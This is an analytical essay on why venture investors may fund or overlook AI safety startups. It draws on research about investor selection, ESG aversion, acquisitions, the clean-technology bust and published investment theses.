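Some investors now use software to help sort startups at an early stage. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Venture Capital* (Hellmann, Gansäuer and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with people in the industry who were introducing AI tools. It found that the tools speed up finding and investigating companies, while people still make the final decision, relying partly on conviction and gut feeling. *Algorithms are deciding which startups get seen by venture capitalists*, a ResponseSource press release about the research, reports that some founders have started rewriting their websites and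 profiles to include keywords and categories they think these tools favour. Hellmann also warns that models trained on past deals may favour founders who resemble those whom investors backed before. A startup with a new kind of safety tool could have a similar problem, because few earlier successes would resemble it.

It is unclear how much investors gain from this selection. About half of the surveyed firms thought picking the right deals contributed more to their returns than finding deals or helping companies afterwards, but only 11% analysed their past decisions quantitatively. *Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?* (Knicker, Bouchaud and Benzaquen, 2026) compared real portfolios with random ones that had the same mix of sectors, places and dates. The real portfolios were no more likely to contain big winners, which casts doubt on investors' ability to choose between similar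 companies. The comparison doesn't test whether a good thesis helps investors choose a sector, because the random portfolios copied the real ones' sectors.

Backing from well-known investors may help a startup hire. In *Do Startups Benefit from Their Investors' Reputation?*, Bernstein, Mehta and colleagues ran an experiment on AngelList's job site that randomly varied whether job seekers saw that a startup had a top-tier investor or had recently raised money. The same startup attracted significantly more interest when job seekers knew about a top-tier investor, especially if the startup was at an early stage. News of recent funding made no difference. If leading funds avoided interpretability companies, those companies might find it harder to hire good engineers, and their products could be worse as a result.

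### The penalty for a social mission

Investors might also avoid some safety tools because of how founders describe them. A founder who talks about protecting the public may seem less interested in making money. In an interview for *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), one founder recalled that some investors cared about the company's ethical approach while others were "turned off by it". The company mostly sought investors who shared its values and weren't afraid to lose some sales.

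Zhang and Zou (2025), in *ESG Aversion*, tested a related reaction in an experiment with 129 venture investors and 409 startup founders in the United States. ESG stands for environmental, social and governance, concerns that some investors consider alongside profit. Investors rated hypothetical startups, and founders rated hypothetical investors. Participants had a reason to answer honestly because an algorithm used their ratings to recommend real startups or investors to them. Zhang and Zou randomly gave some profiles an ESG attribute, such as an environmental focus, and separately varied other features that investors and founders care about.

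An ESG attribute lowered investors' interest in a startup by about 5.1% and founders' interest in an investor by about 5.7%. The effect was strongest for environmental attributes. Among investors, the ESG effect was about half as large as the benefit of a founder's elite education.

Participants also rated how profitable each potential partner would be and how likely it was to want to work with them. ESG profiles scored lower on both, by margins similar to the drop in interest. Zhang and Zou told participants to treat every profile as belonging to their own industry and stage of development, so a sector mismatch shouldn't explain the lower scores.

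To separate beliefs from tastes, Zhang and Zou use a model of how people rate a profile. In simplified form,

rating = (p × prior belief + e × evidence) ÷ (p + e) + liking

The prior belief is what an investor expects from companies of this type, including how profitable they are and how likely they are to accept the investor. The evidence is what the investor learns from the profile about this particular company. The weights p and e reflect how much the investor trusts the prior belief and the evidence, respectively. Liking covers everything the investor values besides financial returns.

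For example, suppose an investor expects ordinary startups to score 6 out of 10 and ESG startups to score 4, then sees one of each whose profile looks like a 7. If the investor weights the prior belief and the evidence equally, the ordinary startup gets 6.5 and the ESG startup 5.5. A bonus of 0.4 because the investor likes the mission raises the ESG startup to 5.9. If the evidence counts three times as much as the prior belief, the ordinary startup gets 6.75 and the ESG startup 6.65, including the bonus. Under this model, a company can overcome most of the penalty with convincing evidence, such as a good sales record, but a seed-stage company usually has little evidence to offer.

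Zhang and Zou then tried to measure liking separately from beliefs about profit. They offered the same participants extra recommendations in return for part of a lottery prize, and told them that the extra matches would be just as good as the original ones. For some participants, chosen at random, the extra recommendations favoured ESG partners. Investors in this group were more than twice as likely to pay as investors offered a neutral list, and founders were about 32% more likely.

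Many investors seem to like ESG companies but expect to earn less from them. The experiment doesn't show whether these companies really are weaker businesses or whether investors are wrong and are overlooking good ones.

Several checks support the results. Participants responded to founders' experience and education in the expected ways, and the main results held up in a separate sample of startups from the business database Crunchbase. But the sample of 129 investors is small. Zhang and Zou's definition of liking also includes social pressure, so some participants may have paid for the ESG list because doing so seemed respectable.

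An ESG label is only a rough stand-in for a safety tool. The label means that a company has aims besides profit, whereas a safety tool is a product it sells. A head of security who buys a filter against prompt injection wants to protect their own company, whatever the mission of the filter's seller. Many participants associated ESG with weaker profits or extra constraints, such as environmental requirements, that wouldn't apply to most testing software. ESG has also become a political issue in the United States, which may have affected their answers.

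Asking participants to imagine that every company was in their own industry made the comparison fairer, but it also removed much of what makes safety tools hard to fund. A real investor considering a startup that tests AI models for dangerous abilities would worry that it had only ten possible customers. The ESG penalty is probably most relevant to tools that founders promote as protection for the public. A more direct experiment would describe the same evaluation product to some investors as a way to avoid lawsuits and to others as a way to prevent disasters.

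### What 56 investors said about responsible AI

A survey of 56 venture investors, conducted from September 2025 to February 2026, had much more encouraging results. Most respondents thought that companies with stronger "responsible AI" practices were more likely to succeed financially. Reframe Venture, a network that promotes responsible investment, ran the survey with ImpactVC, a network of funds that seek social benefits, and Project Liberty Institute, a nonprofit that promotes people's control over their data.

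Published percentages for the investors' enthusiasm differ because they come from different questions. Fehlinger (2026) wrote in the organisers' announcement, *Pioneering VC Survey*, that over 90% saw major opportunities in infrastructure for responsible AI, including assurance systems and governance tools. Oliver Nixon, who led the research, gave figures of 91% and 84% in ImpactAlpha's *VCs agree responsible AI is good business*. The head counts below assume that all 56 people answered every question.

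| What investors said | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| There is significant opportunity in the "responsibility stack" | 91% | 51 |
| There is direct opportunity in companies that make responsibility central to what they offer | 84% | 47 |
| Companies with stronger responsible AI practices are more likely to succeed financially | 73% | 41 |
| We have enough expertise in-house | 27% | 15 |
| Our firm is good at assessing AI risks | 14% | 8 |

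The 73% rises to 83% among investors with more than five years' experience. Nixon also reported that 74% felt confident about ESG in general. No whole number of people out of 56 gives 74%, so some respondents probably skipped the question.

The respondents were unusually likely to be sympathetic because they were recruited through two groups devoted to responsible or socially useful investing. The organisers distributed the survey through the Reframe Venture and ImpactVC communities, according to Project Liberty Institute's *Venture Capital Tools for Responsible and Impactful Investment in AI* (2025). Reframe Venture had about 500 venture investors and ImpactVC had more than 700 members, though many may have belonged to both. In December 2025, Reframe Venture's *Almost-Year-End-Wrap-Up* (2025) reported 50 replies and appealed for 100, but only six more arrived before the survey closed. Most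 members therefore didn't complete the ten-minute questionnaire, and those who did were probably the most interested.

The sample included people from some of the world's largest venture firms, according to Nixon. But they could call a market promising without investing in it, and they didn't have to say whether they had. "Responsible AI" is also a much broader category than safety tools. It includes how a company handles data and whether its products weaken people's control over their work. These answers therefore can't establish that investors in general are keen on evaluation, interpretability or security companies.

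The admissions of weakness are more informative, because investors have less reason to exaggerate them. Only eight of 56 sympathetic investors thought their firms were good at assessing AI risks, and the rest of the industry is unlikely to be much better. The organisers also have some stake in this finding, since Reframe Venture trains investors in responsible AI. Still, it suggests that investors could like the idea of safety companies but overlook them, because an investor who can't assess AI risks will struggle to tell a rigorous testing company from a superficial one.

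Limited partners, the investors in venture funds, report a similar lack of expertise. *Investors Backing Venture Capital Are Concerned by the Social Impact of AI* (Fehlinger, 2025) announced a study of American and European limited partners, three quarters of whom considered the harmful side effects of data and AI technology a significant long-term investment risk. Only 19% thought they had enough in-house expertise, according to ImpactAlpha's *Responsible AI is top of mind for big institutional LPs*. About half of the 56 venture investors expected responsible AI to come up when they next raised a fund, so pressure from limited partners may increase.

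### Policies, costly actions and due diligence

If investors value responsible AI as much as the 56 said, startups that take it seriously should raise more money. *The Role of Ethics in AI Startup Product Development* (Impink, 2024) reports a survey that tested this. The survey went to 4,593 AI startups, mostly in Europe and the United States, and received 376 replies (8%). About 59% of respondents had ethical AI principles, but they had not raised more money than the others.

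Startups that had taken costly actions on AI ethics, such as discarding data, turning down business or hiring programmers from minority groups, tended to raise more money. The relationship was weak for startups that had taken only one such action and significant for those that had taken three or more, according to *Start-ups and AI ethics*, a summary of the research by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. Among startups with an AI ethics policy, 40% had never taken a costly action to enforce it.

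The researchers suggest that investors learn very little from a policy because any startup can copy one from another company's website. Discarding a flawed dataset is harder to fake. If investors rewarded startups for paying for rigorous independent tests, startups would have a reason to buy them from evaluation companies even before their own customers asked for them.

The survey can't show that investors reward such behaviour. The connection could run the other way, since a startup that has just raised $10 million can more easily afford to turn down a dubious customer or hire an ethics expert. The researchers accounted for some other differences, such as whether a startup was near a major venture capital centre and whether its founder had an MBA, but they didn't assign the actions at random, whereas Zhang and Zou randomly assigned ESG labels. The actions mostly concern data, staff and expert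 advice, so the survey offers little evidence on whether investors care if a startup buys safety tools.

Investors could encourage such purchases through due diligence, the investigation they do before investing. But fewer than half of the 56 investors included responsible AI in it at all, according to UK Private Capital's *Field Notes from SuperReturn Venture* (2026). Time for due diligence is also limited, and in the survey by Gompers and colleagues, software and internet specialists spent an average of 76 hours on each deal, compared with 120 hours for healthcare specialists.

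Guidance for investors is easy to find. Radical Ventures, an AI-only venture firm, has published a framework based on the questions it uses internally. In late 2025, Reframe Venture and its partners released questions on topics such as a startup's data, suppliers and technical weaknesses. Outside scrutiny of venture firms dates to at least 2023, when Amnesty International USA's *Digitally Divided* included scorecards on how they considered human rights when investing in generative AI.

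Some of the most detailed questions concern whether a startup's claims are true. UT Ventures' *AI Due Diligence Framework* (2026), from the University of Tennessee, suggests asking for server logs to confirm that software does the work automatically, and asking what the operations staff do all day. It also suggests asking which outside benchmarks the startup has run, whether they suit the product, and how its scores compare with those of widely available models. It warns that a company may have trained its system to score well on a benchmark without making the system more useful.

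Asking these questions protects investors from overpaying, so venture firms have a selfish reason to pay for evaluation. But the potential market looks modest. The median firm in the Gompers survey investigated 12 companies a year. If 1,000 firms each investigated that many and paid $10,000 for an independent test of each company, they would spend $120 million a year. This estimate is generous, because many of the companies wouldn't be selling AI products and investors could run some of the tests themselves.

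## What data on past venture investments and acquisitions show

Records of past deals show that investors have increasingly invested in software over the past forty years. Charles River Ventures, founded in 1970, put nearly all of its first fund into 18 companies, including ones working on an electric car, birth control for dogs and equipment for pig farms. Only eight of the 18 worked in communications, information technology or human health. By December 2019, information technology made up about 90% of the firm's listed investments. Lerner and Nanda, who use the firm as an example, found that the whole industry had moved the same way. Hardware of all kinds took 42% of US venture money in the late 1980s and has since lost much of its share to software and services.

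Patents show a similar narrowing. Between 2008 and 2017, venture-backed companies filed 48% of their patents in ten of the US patent office's technology classes. Among all other applicants, the ten most popular classes accounted for 24%.

Software also earned the highest returns. Sand Hill Econometrics, which builds indexes of venture deals, estimated that from December 1991 to September 2019, software deals returned 24% a year before fees and profit shares, compared with 17% for hardware, 13% for healthcare and 2% for clean technology. Over ten years, $1 million would grow to about $8.6 million at the software rate and $1.2 million at the clean-technology rate. Returns like these gave investors a reason to prefer software even without a thesis. But the figures cover only companies that investors funded, so they can't show whether better ones went without money.

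Lerner and Nanda argue that ten-year venture funds lead investors to prefer products whose demand becomes clear quickly, as it usually does for software but not for a new battery material. Biotechnology is slow too, but the system for approving drugs and paying for them lets investors estimate what a drug will be worth if its trials succeed.

Safety tools are mostly software, which investors favour, but demand for some of them depends, as with a new battery, on a technical result that could take years. The makers of an interpretability tool for finding out whether a model is concealing something can learn within months whether engineers will try it. It takes longer to learn whether the tool's findings are reliable enough to act on, and developers may not pay much until they are. A new generation of models may also force the startup to check its method again. A fund in its fourth year therefore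 has good reason to prefer the chatbot-testing company, which can offer twenty airlines a free trial and count how many pay afterwards.

A few large funds hold much of the money behind these preferences. The top 50 of 985 US venture investors raised half of the roughly $284 billion total. Including less traditional investors, such as the Japanese group SoftBank, raises the top 50's share to 68%. Of the 265 partners at the largest venture firms who sat on a company board, more than 90% worked in or around San Francisco, Boston or New York, and three quarters had attended an Ivy League university, Caltech, MIT or Stanford. Lerner and Nanda think this could narrow the range of products that get built, but they present it as a question for research.

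### More innovation, but of what kind?

Venture-backed companies are two to four times as likely as others to file highly influential patents, according to research that Lerner and Nanda cite, but investors may have picked companies that would have done well anyway. To find out whether the investors made a difference, economists look for natural experiments, outside events that change funding or oversight for reasons unrelated to a company's prospects.

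A 1979 ruling on US pension funds brought a large amount of money into venture capital, for reasons unrelated to whether promising inventions were about to appear. In a 2000 study, which Lerner and Nanda review, Kortum and Lerner concluded that the extra money increased patenting, and so that venture capital was causing innovation as well as finding it.

Another natural experiment used new airline routes. If a Boston venture firm owns part of a Texas startup and an airline opens a direct flight between them, the firm can visit more often. Because the firm chose the startup before the route existed, its skill at choosing can't explain any later improvement. Bernstein, Giroud and Townsend, in *The Impact of Venture Capital Monitoring*, found that startups became more innovative and more likely to reach a successful exit after such routes opened. Their data covered nearly 23,000 startups and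 more than 3,000 venture firms over 30 years, according to MIT News, and they accounted for regional economic trends in case airlines were adding flights to places that were already booming. Almost 90% of the investors they surveyed said that direct flights led to more contact with their companies.

The airline study, which is about investors' attention more than their money, suggests that a safety startup without a venture backer misses out on useful supervision as well as funding.

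Neither experiment shows which products the extra money or attention produced. Suppose startups file 100 patents on chatbots and 10 on testing them one year, then 150 and 10 the next, after new money arrives. Total filings rise by 45%, but testing's share falls from 9% to 6%. A study that counted only total patents would find the same increase in innovation if all the growth had been in testing.

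### Designing products for acquirers

In *The Acquisition Option and Startup Innovations*, Warg (2022) measured the direction of startups' innovation by comparing the words in their patents and trademarks with those of listed US companies that might buy them. The sample began with 33,435 venture-backed US startups founded since 1980. Trademarks were useful because they list the goods and services a company sells, including many it could not patent. About 55% of the startups had a trademark, but only 22% had a patent.

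Warg's measure counts each distinct word once, however often it appears, and ignores common words such as "the":

similarity = words in common ÷ √(startup's words × acquirer's words)

For example, if a startup's trademarks use 20 different words, a large company's trademarks use 500, and 15 words appear in both, the similarity is 15 ÷ √(20 × 500), or 0.15. Warg multiplies this by 100, for a score of 15. Identical vocabularies would score 100.

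For each startup, Warg took the ten most similar large companies and counted how many other startups close to each company had recently been acquired. New patents and trademarks tended towards areas with more acquisitions. An increase of one standard deviation in acquisition activity was associated with a similarity score 2% to 4% higher than average.

Founders may have been following customers, though, since startups and buyers both gather where demand is growing. Warg therefore studied another set of pension rules. At different times, US states began letting their public pension funds invest in venture capital, which brought more money to local startups. If founders shape products for acquirers partly because they may run out of other options, easier funding should make them do so less. In states that changed their rules, startups' similarity scores fell by about 2% for trademarks and 4.5%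 for patents, compared with startups in the same industry in other states.

These effects are small, and they don't show that founders abandoned one kind of product for another. The measure also can't distinguish a product that would improve an acquirer's existing product from one that would compete with it, because both would be described in similar words. It doesn't separate market leaders from weaker rivals, which a test of Bryan and Hovenkamp's model would require. If the result holds for AI, an evaluation startup with several interested funds would be somewhat freer to build tests for every developer's models, while one that expected to need a quick sale would have more reason to fit its tests to a single cloud provider's service.

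### What happens when large companies buy startups

Banning acquisitions would remove startups' reason to please acquirers, but it might also leave fewer startups. In simulations by Eisfeld (2025), in *Entry and Acquisitions in Software Markets*, banning all startup acquisitions reduced startup entry by about 16% in the average market for business software. Blocking only high-priced purchases by incumbents slightly increased entry.

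An earlier version of the paper, Eisfeld (2024), described the method, which groups competing products by their descriptions on Capterra, a website for comparing business software, and combines these groups with records of when startups began and who bought them. In the model, founders enter a market if they expect enough profit from competing and from an eventual sale or stock market listing. Acquisitions can encourage entry by offering founders a payout, but they can also discourage it by making a small competitor part of a powerful one. The payout matters a great deal in business software, where more than 90% of successful venture-backed startups were sold rather than listed, compared with half in biotechnology and pharmaceuticals.

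Entry by new companies tended to fall after established software companies made major acquisitions, but not after financial investors or companies from other industries made them. This helps explain why a selective ban on acquisitions could do better than a complete one.

Founders in the model decide whether to enter a particular market, but they don't choose among markets. The 16% therefore estimates how many startups would be lost and does not measure whether the remaining ones would build more useful products. In the 2024 version, entry fell most where competing was unprofitable compared with selling the company. An evaluation startup with ten possible customers would be in that position, so a complete ban could deter such startups more than most.

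Studies of what investors do after an acquisition disagree. In *Killers on the road of emerging start-ups*, Koski, Kässi and Braesemann used purchases from 2003 to 2021 to compare product categories before and after Google, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon, Facebook or IBM first bought a startup there, with categories without such purchases as a control. Over the next five years, entry fell by more than 20% relative to the control categories in both the United States and the European Union. Venture funding also declined, by 56% in the European Union.

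Koski and colleagues interpret this as a "kill zone", where newcomers and investors stay away from markets that a giant has entered. They acknowledge that investors may instead have been hoping to sell to the giant and left once it had bought the most promising company. The giants may also have bought into fashionable categories just as the fashion was passing. In the United States, those categories had unusually high funding before the purchase, but the gap had already narrowed between three and two years beforehand. Matching categories by industry and recent growth reduces this problem but may not remove it.

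*The Signaling Value of Technology Venture Acquisitions* (Jin, Leccese and Wagman, 2025) reports the opposite result. Jin and colleagues matched 2,023 US startups acquired between 2014 and 2016 with similar startups that stayed independent. For each startup in both groups, they identified a small set of others with similar business descriptions. After an acquisition, average venture investment in the acquired startup's set tripled relative to the comparison sets, and the chance that a new startup in the set raised venture money rose by almost 7%. The effect did not differ significantly when the buyer was one of the largest technology companies. Jin had previously worked at Amazon, and both Jin and Wagman had consulted for companies covered by the study.

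Both findings could be right, because a purchase might attract money to close imitators while investment in the broader category falls. For safety tools, the conditions in which Jin and colleagues found the strongest effects matter more than the average effect. Acquisitions attracted more money to areas with few startups and to areas where investors and acquirers were already active. Interpretability meets the first condition but not the second, since it has few startups and little past investment. AI security fits the second condition better, because large companies have already bought startups there.

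### Lessons from the clean-technology bust

Clean energy resembles many safety tools in that much of its benefit goes to people who don't pay for it. Venture investors rushed into the field between 2005 and 2008, when it received more than 8% of all venture rounds, but its share had dropped to about 3% by the late 2010s. Investors put over $25 billion into clean-technology startups from 2006 to 2011 and got back less than half.

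In Lerner and Nanda's account, investors were too impatient for clean-energy companies, which need a lot of money and take a long time to prove themselves. A competing explanation is weak demand. Power companies could burn coal without paying for most of the damage it caused, so they had little reason to buy something cleaner. Van den Heuvel and Popp (2022), in *The Role of Venture Capital and Governments in Clean Energy*, tested these explanations with data on 149,358 US companies in clean energy, electric vehicles, information technology and biotechnology.

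They first looked at digital energy startups, which make products such as smart sensors and software for managing batteries. These startups need about as much money as other information technology companies, so they should have done well if high capital needs were the main problem. The table shows how much startups raised between their Series A round and an exit, and how much more likely startups with a Series A were to reach an exit than those without one.

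| Type of startup | Average raised after Series A | Exit advantage, launched 2003–2009 | Exit advantage, launched 2010–2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital clean energy | $49.6 million | 44 points | 12 points (not significant) |
| Other clean energy | $94.2 million | 11 points | 3 points (not significant) |
| Information technology | $50.1 million | 42 points | 36 points |
| Biotechnology | $80.4 million | 21 points | 36 points |

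Digital energy startups did well at first, but their advantage didn't last, and investors noticed. About a quarter of the digital energy startups launched in 2011 raised a Series A, compared with little more than 5% of those launched in 2016 and 2017. Biotechnology kept its advantage despite needing much more money.

The exit advantage can also be used to test whether investors neglected clean-energy companies. If capital was scarce, investors could fund only the best companies, and those should have outperformed the rest by more than in other industries, but they didn't. However, the advantage could also be small because investors judged energy companies poorly, even if money was scarce. The data also leave out companies that nobody founded because funding seemed hopeless.

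An election provides more direct evidence on demand. In January 2010, the Republican Scott Brown unexpectedly won the Senate seat of the late Ted Kennedy, a Democrat. Democrats no longer had the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster, so they had no realistic hope of passing a national limit on carbon emissions. Investors now had reason to expect fewer customers for clean energy, though the technology and its costs had not changed. Clean-energy companies made up 4.9% of the startups raising a first Series A in the nine months before Brown's win and 3.7% in the nine months after.

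Van den Heuvel and Popp also expected investors to become choosier, so that the companies they backed after the election would do better than those they backed just before it. The later companies did do better on several measures, but this part of the study included only about 34 clean-energy startups, and the sale or listing value was known for just three. The Copenhagen climate summit had also failed a month before the election, so Brown's win may not explain all of the change, although both events lowered expected demand.

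Even patient investors would have faced clean energy's thin profit margins, which stay thin because customers can't tell solar electricity from coal electricity. Only 1.6% of clean-energy startups with a Series A returned at least ten times the investors' money, compared with 2.1% in information technology and 2.6% in biotechnology. The best clean-energy investment returned 56 times the money, while 36 digital startups returned more than 100 times.

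Weak demand explains the bust better than impatient capital does, though van den Heuvel and Popp could not rule out financing problems. Their findings on public funding are consistent with this. Clean-energy and electric-vehicle startups that received early public funding were about 21 percentage points more likely to raise a Series A, but after that they were no more likely than others to reach an exit. By analogy, a grant could help an evaluation startup reach its next funding round without helping it find customers.

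The analogy is loose, because most safety tools are cheaper to develop than solar panels and differ more from one another than units of electricity do. It fits best for tools whose sales depend on a future law, such as tests for dangerous abilities. If such a law were unexpectedly delayed, researchers could do a similar study by comparing investment in those tools with investment in security filters that companies buy for their own protection.

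### When a startup has few possible acquirers

Even a startup with a valuable product and patient investors can be a poor investment if only one or two companies could buy it. *Science, Startups, and the Problem of Value Capture* (Masclans, 2025) examined 5,823 purchases of startups by listed US companies between 1990 and 2022. Masclans estimated the startup's gain from the sale price and the money investors had put in, estimated the acquirer's gain from the change in its share price when it announced the deal, and added the two to get the total value created.

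In these preliminary results, startups built on new scientific research kept 46 cents of each dollar of value, while other startups kept 61 cents, but the science-based startups' deals created about 20% more total value. Masclans attributes the smaller share largely to weaker bargaining power. Science-based startups found it harder to grow on their own and had fewer potential acquirers, up to 40% fewer in sectors such as energy and manufacturing, so acquirers facing little competition could offer lower prices.

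The penalty was not universal, and it was smallest in the life sciences, where strong patents and standard clinical trials make it easier to show what an invention is worth. The sample leaves out startups that failed or sold to private companies, and science-based startups may need to be unusually valuable to reach a sale.

An interpretability startup could face the same problem if only a few frontier developers had both the models and the staff to use its method. Suppose a sale would create $100 million of value. At the average rates, the startup would keep $46 million if it resembled the science-based companies and $61 million if it resembled the others. A fund that needed the startup to keep $61 million would turn it down, even if the fund understood the product and expected customers to pay for it.

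## Published theses and market maps, and the products that followed

Deal records show which companies investors backed, but not what they were looking for. Some investors describe that in essays, market maps and lists of startups they would like to fund. These documents are partly advertising, and firms often publish them after they have started investing, but they show which products investors were willing to name in public and when they first named a safety tool.

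### The first maps of generative AI

Sequoia Capital, a venture firm that has invested in Apple and Google, published an early thesis, *Generative AI*, in September 2022, about two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The firm argued that models had become good, cheap and accessible enough for outside developers to build products on them, much as smartphones had created a market for apps. It also argued that AI could generate trillions of dollars in value if it made billions of knowledge and creative workers at least 10% more productive.

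Sequoia's essay described six kinds of model (text, code, images, speech, video and 3D, and other fields such as music and biology) and eight uses for them (copywriting, specialised writing assistants, code generation, art, games, advertising, design and social media). None of these 14 categories covered tools for evaluating, interpreting or securing AI. The essay mentioned "trust & safety" once, as an unresolved problem alongside copyright and costs.

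The essay ended with an invitation to founders, but the market already existed. Sequoia had made several investments in it, and Workweek's *AI Arrives* (2022) put the number of companies at a few dozen. In October, Sequoia followed the essay with a market map, according to The Decoder's *Sequoia Capital bets on generative AI* (2022).

In January 2023, the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) published *Who Owns the Generative AI Platform?*, which asked which companies would keep the money that customers spent. It divided the market into applications, models and infrastructure, and judged infrastructure the likely winner so far. It roughly estimated that AI application companies spent 20% to 40% of their revenue on running and adapting models, and that model providers paid about half of their revenue to cloud companies. An application that earned $100 might therefore pay $30 to a model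 provider, which would pay $15 to a cloud company.

The three partners left most tools for operating and monitoring models out of their essay because these were "not yet highly standardized", and promised to cover them later. A reader looking for promising categories in the essay wouldn't have found any safety tools.

In June 2023, a16z published *Emerging Architectures for LLM Applications* (Bornstein and Radovanovic, 2023), a map of the software that developers were using to build on language models. It listed 14 categories, of which two included safety tools and none was for interpretability. Products in the "logging" category recorded and evaluated models' answers, mostly to help developers improve their prompts or choose a model. The "validation" category included Guardrails, which checks outputs, and Rebuff, which detects prompt injection.

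Bornstein and Radovanovic based the map on conversations with founders and engineers. Most of them had not "gone deep" on operational tools, though some logging products were fairly widely used. This suggests that investors noticed these tools before demand for them was strong. But the people interviewed were not typical customers. Some, such as Shreya Rajpal of Guardrails, made products on the map, and a bank's head of security might have answered differently. Investors can also discover demand by using a product themselves. The a16z partner who led an investment in the evaluation company Braintrust was already a satisfied user.

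Sequoia Capital first mentioned evaluation in *Generative AI's Act Two*, the follow-up it published a year after its original thesis. The follow-up listed five groups of techniques and tools for developing AI products, one of which included software to "evaluate, improve and monitor" models in use. By then, many companies had products to test, and customers were losing interest in them. For a typical generative AI app, 14% of monthly users used it on any given day, compared with 60% to 65% for some of the best consumer companies. Better testing could help a company keep its customers, so it had its own reason to pay for testing.

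### Requests for startups and markets measured in wages

Y Combinator, which invests in large groups of very young startups several times a year, publishes a list of ideas it wants founders to pursue. Its February 2024 list was the first since 2018 to cover multiple categories, Garfinkle (2024) reported in *What Y Combinator partner Dalton Caldwell is looking for*. The list included "explainable AI", a field that overlaps with interpretability.

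None of the three seasonal lists Y Combinator published in 2026 included a request specifically for safety tools. The Spring list contained 10 ideas and the Summer list 16, according to hooda's table *Y Combinator Requests for Startups, 2008–2026*. The ideas ranged from stablecoin services to defence against drone swarms. The closest recent request, from Fall 2025, was for tools to build, monitor and debug systems of several AI agents.

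The Winter 2027 list in Y Combinator's *Requests for Startups* has 11 ideas. One is for companies that help businesses own their models, partly by turning everyday work into tests. Another is for AI that runs inside banks and nuclear plants with no internet connection, which requires security accreditation. In both, a safety function is one part of a larger product. Y Combinator says the ideas are only a fraction of what it funds, so the absence of safety startups from the list doesn't mean that it turns them away.

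Sequoia Capital's *Services*, from March 2026, offers another thesis, which measures markets by how much companies pay people to do the work. A company might spend $10,000 a year on accounting software and $120,000 on an accountant. Julien Bek, the Sequoia partner who wrote it, argues that the next great company will do the accounting itself and compete for the larger budget. A startup that sells a tool has to worry that the next model will include the same feature, while one that sells finished work can use the better model to cut its costs.

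Bek lists ten markets: insurance brokerage, accounting and audit, medical billing, insurance claims, tax advice, routine legal work, IT services, procurement, recruitment and management consulting. Their stated sizes total roughly $1.1 trillion to $1.4 trillion, though some figures cover only outsourced work in the United States. Bek also ranks the markets inconsistently, calling both insurance brokerage and recruitment the largest on the list but giving a higher figure for consulting.

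A wage bill is also a poor estimate of future sales. If an AI company closes a customer's books for $30,000 instead of $120,000, and competitors match its price, three quarters of the supposed market disappears. Lower prices might attract new customers, but the amount of work bought would have to quadruple to restore the original total.

This way of measuring markets puts some safety tools at a disadvantage. Nobody was paid to test AI chatbots before companies had them, so the wage bill for that work began at zero. The chatbot-testing startup could still point to the money airlines spend on checking calls handled by people, and a security company could point to existing security staff. An interpretability company would struggle to find a comparable budget outside the frontier developers, so an investor could overlook it even when applying Bek's method carefully.

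The table shows where safety tools appear in these documents.

| Document | Published | Categories or ideas | Evaluation | Interpretability | AI security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequoia, first thesis | September 2022 | 14 | None | None | None |
| a16z, platform essay | January 2023 | 3 | None | None | None |
| a16z, software map | June 2023 | 14 | Logging, validation | None | Validation |
| Sequoia, follow-up | September 2023 | 5 | Developer tools | None | None |
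| Y Combinator, Spring and Summer lists | 2026 | 26 | None | None | None |
| Sequoia, services thesis | March 2026 | 10 | None | None | None |
| Y Combinator, Winter 2027 list | Late 2026 | 11 | None | None | None |

Evaluation and security appeared in these lists in June 2023, nine months after Sequoia's first thesis, and interpretability appeared in February 2024 under a different name. The lists aren't directly comparable, because evaluation fits more naturally on a map of developers' tools than in a list of industries. They are also a small selection of what these firms publish.

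### What a category name does

Investors often copy one another, so naming a category can attract money to it. VC Cafe's *Requests for Startups*, written by an investor, predicts that if Y Combinator called "Agentic Security" the hottest new category, several startups in it would soon get funding. The example is hypothetical, and agentic security isn't on any of the three 2026 lists. An earlier VC Cafe post, *Requests for Startups 2026*, points out that most opportunities come from entrepreneurs rather than investors.

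In *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2012), Elizabeth Pontikes studied the labels that US software companies used from 1990 to 2002. She found that vague labels, which had loose boundaries and were often used alongside several others, made companies less appealing to customers but more appealing to venture capitalists. Customers use labels to find and compare products. Venture capitalists hope to back a company that will define a new market, so they may like a label whose meaning is not yet settled.

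By that logic, a startup offering "AI assurance" might find it easier to impress investors than to sell its product, while one offering a prompt-injection filter would have a clearer pitch to a head of security. A vague category could then have many funded companies but few customers, which an outsider might mistake for proof that buyers don't care about safety.

Popular categories can also attract weak companies. In *The Non-Consensus Entrepreneur* (2017), Pontikes and William Barnett found that software companies crowded into markets after prominent venture investments and avoided them after prominent bankruptcies. Companies that entered unpopular markets tended to do better, probably because only the strongest were willing to try. A safety category that no thesis mentions might therefore contain a few unusually good companies.

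The product category names that matter most to large corporate buyers may come from industry analysts such as Gartner, a research firm that advises companies on buying technology. Neil Pollock and Robin Williams studied these analysts in *Who Decides the Shape of Product Markets?* (2011). Analysts name a type of product, define what it must do and compare the companies selling it. Buyers use the comparisons to make shortlists, and sellers try to meet the definition. If analysts defined a category for chatbot testing, an airline manager would find it easier to request a budget for it. But analysts also learn from their clients' questions, so a new category may reflect demand that already exists.

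### How the predictions turned out

Sequoia graded its own 2022 thesis a year later, listing five things it got right and five it got wrong. It was mostly right about broad developments, such as generative AI becoming a real market and the first hugely popular apps appearing. The mistakes would have mattered more to someone choosing a company. Sequoia had expected application companies to separate from model developers, but the most successful early applications came from companies that did both. It had expected startups to gain a lasting advantage from their users' data, but later decided that customers' habits and networks protected a company better. It also underestimated how quickly Google and Adobe would respond, and had thought that code as good as an intern's and film-quality video were almost a decade away.

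Coding was the clearest success among the eight uses on Sequoia's list. In January 2023, a16z named coding, image generation and copywriting as three categories that already had over $100 million in yearly revenue. An investor who believed the thesis still had to choose between three categories with similar early sales, though Sequoia already considered image generation and copywriting overcrowded in 2022. By March 2026, software engineering accounted for more than half of all use of AI tools across professions, according to Bek. SpaceX bought the coding tool Cursor for $60 billion that year, according to Pan Lingfei (2026), on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn.

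Bornstein and Radovanovic left AI agent software off their June 2023 market map because "agents don't really work yet", though developers were excited about it. By 2026, agents were central to several investors' theses. The omission didn't stop the market from growing once the technology worked, which is some reason to doubt that a similar omission kept interpretability small.

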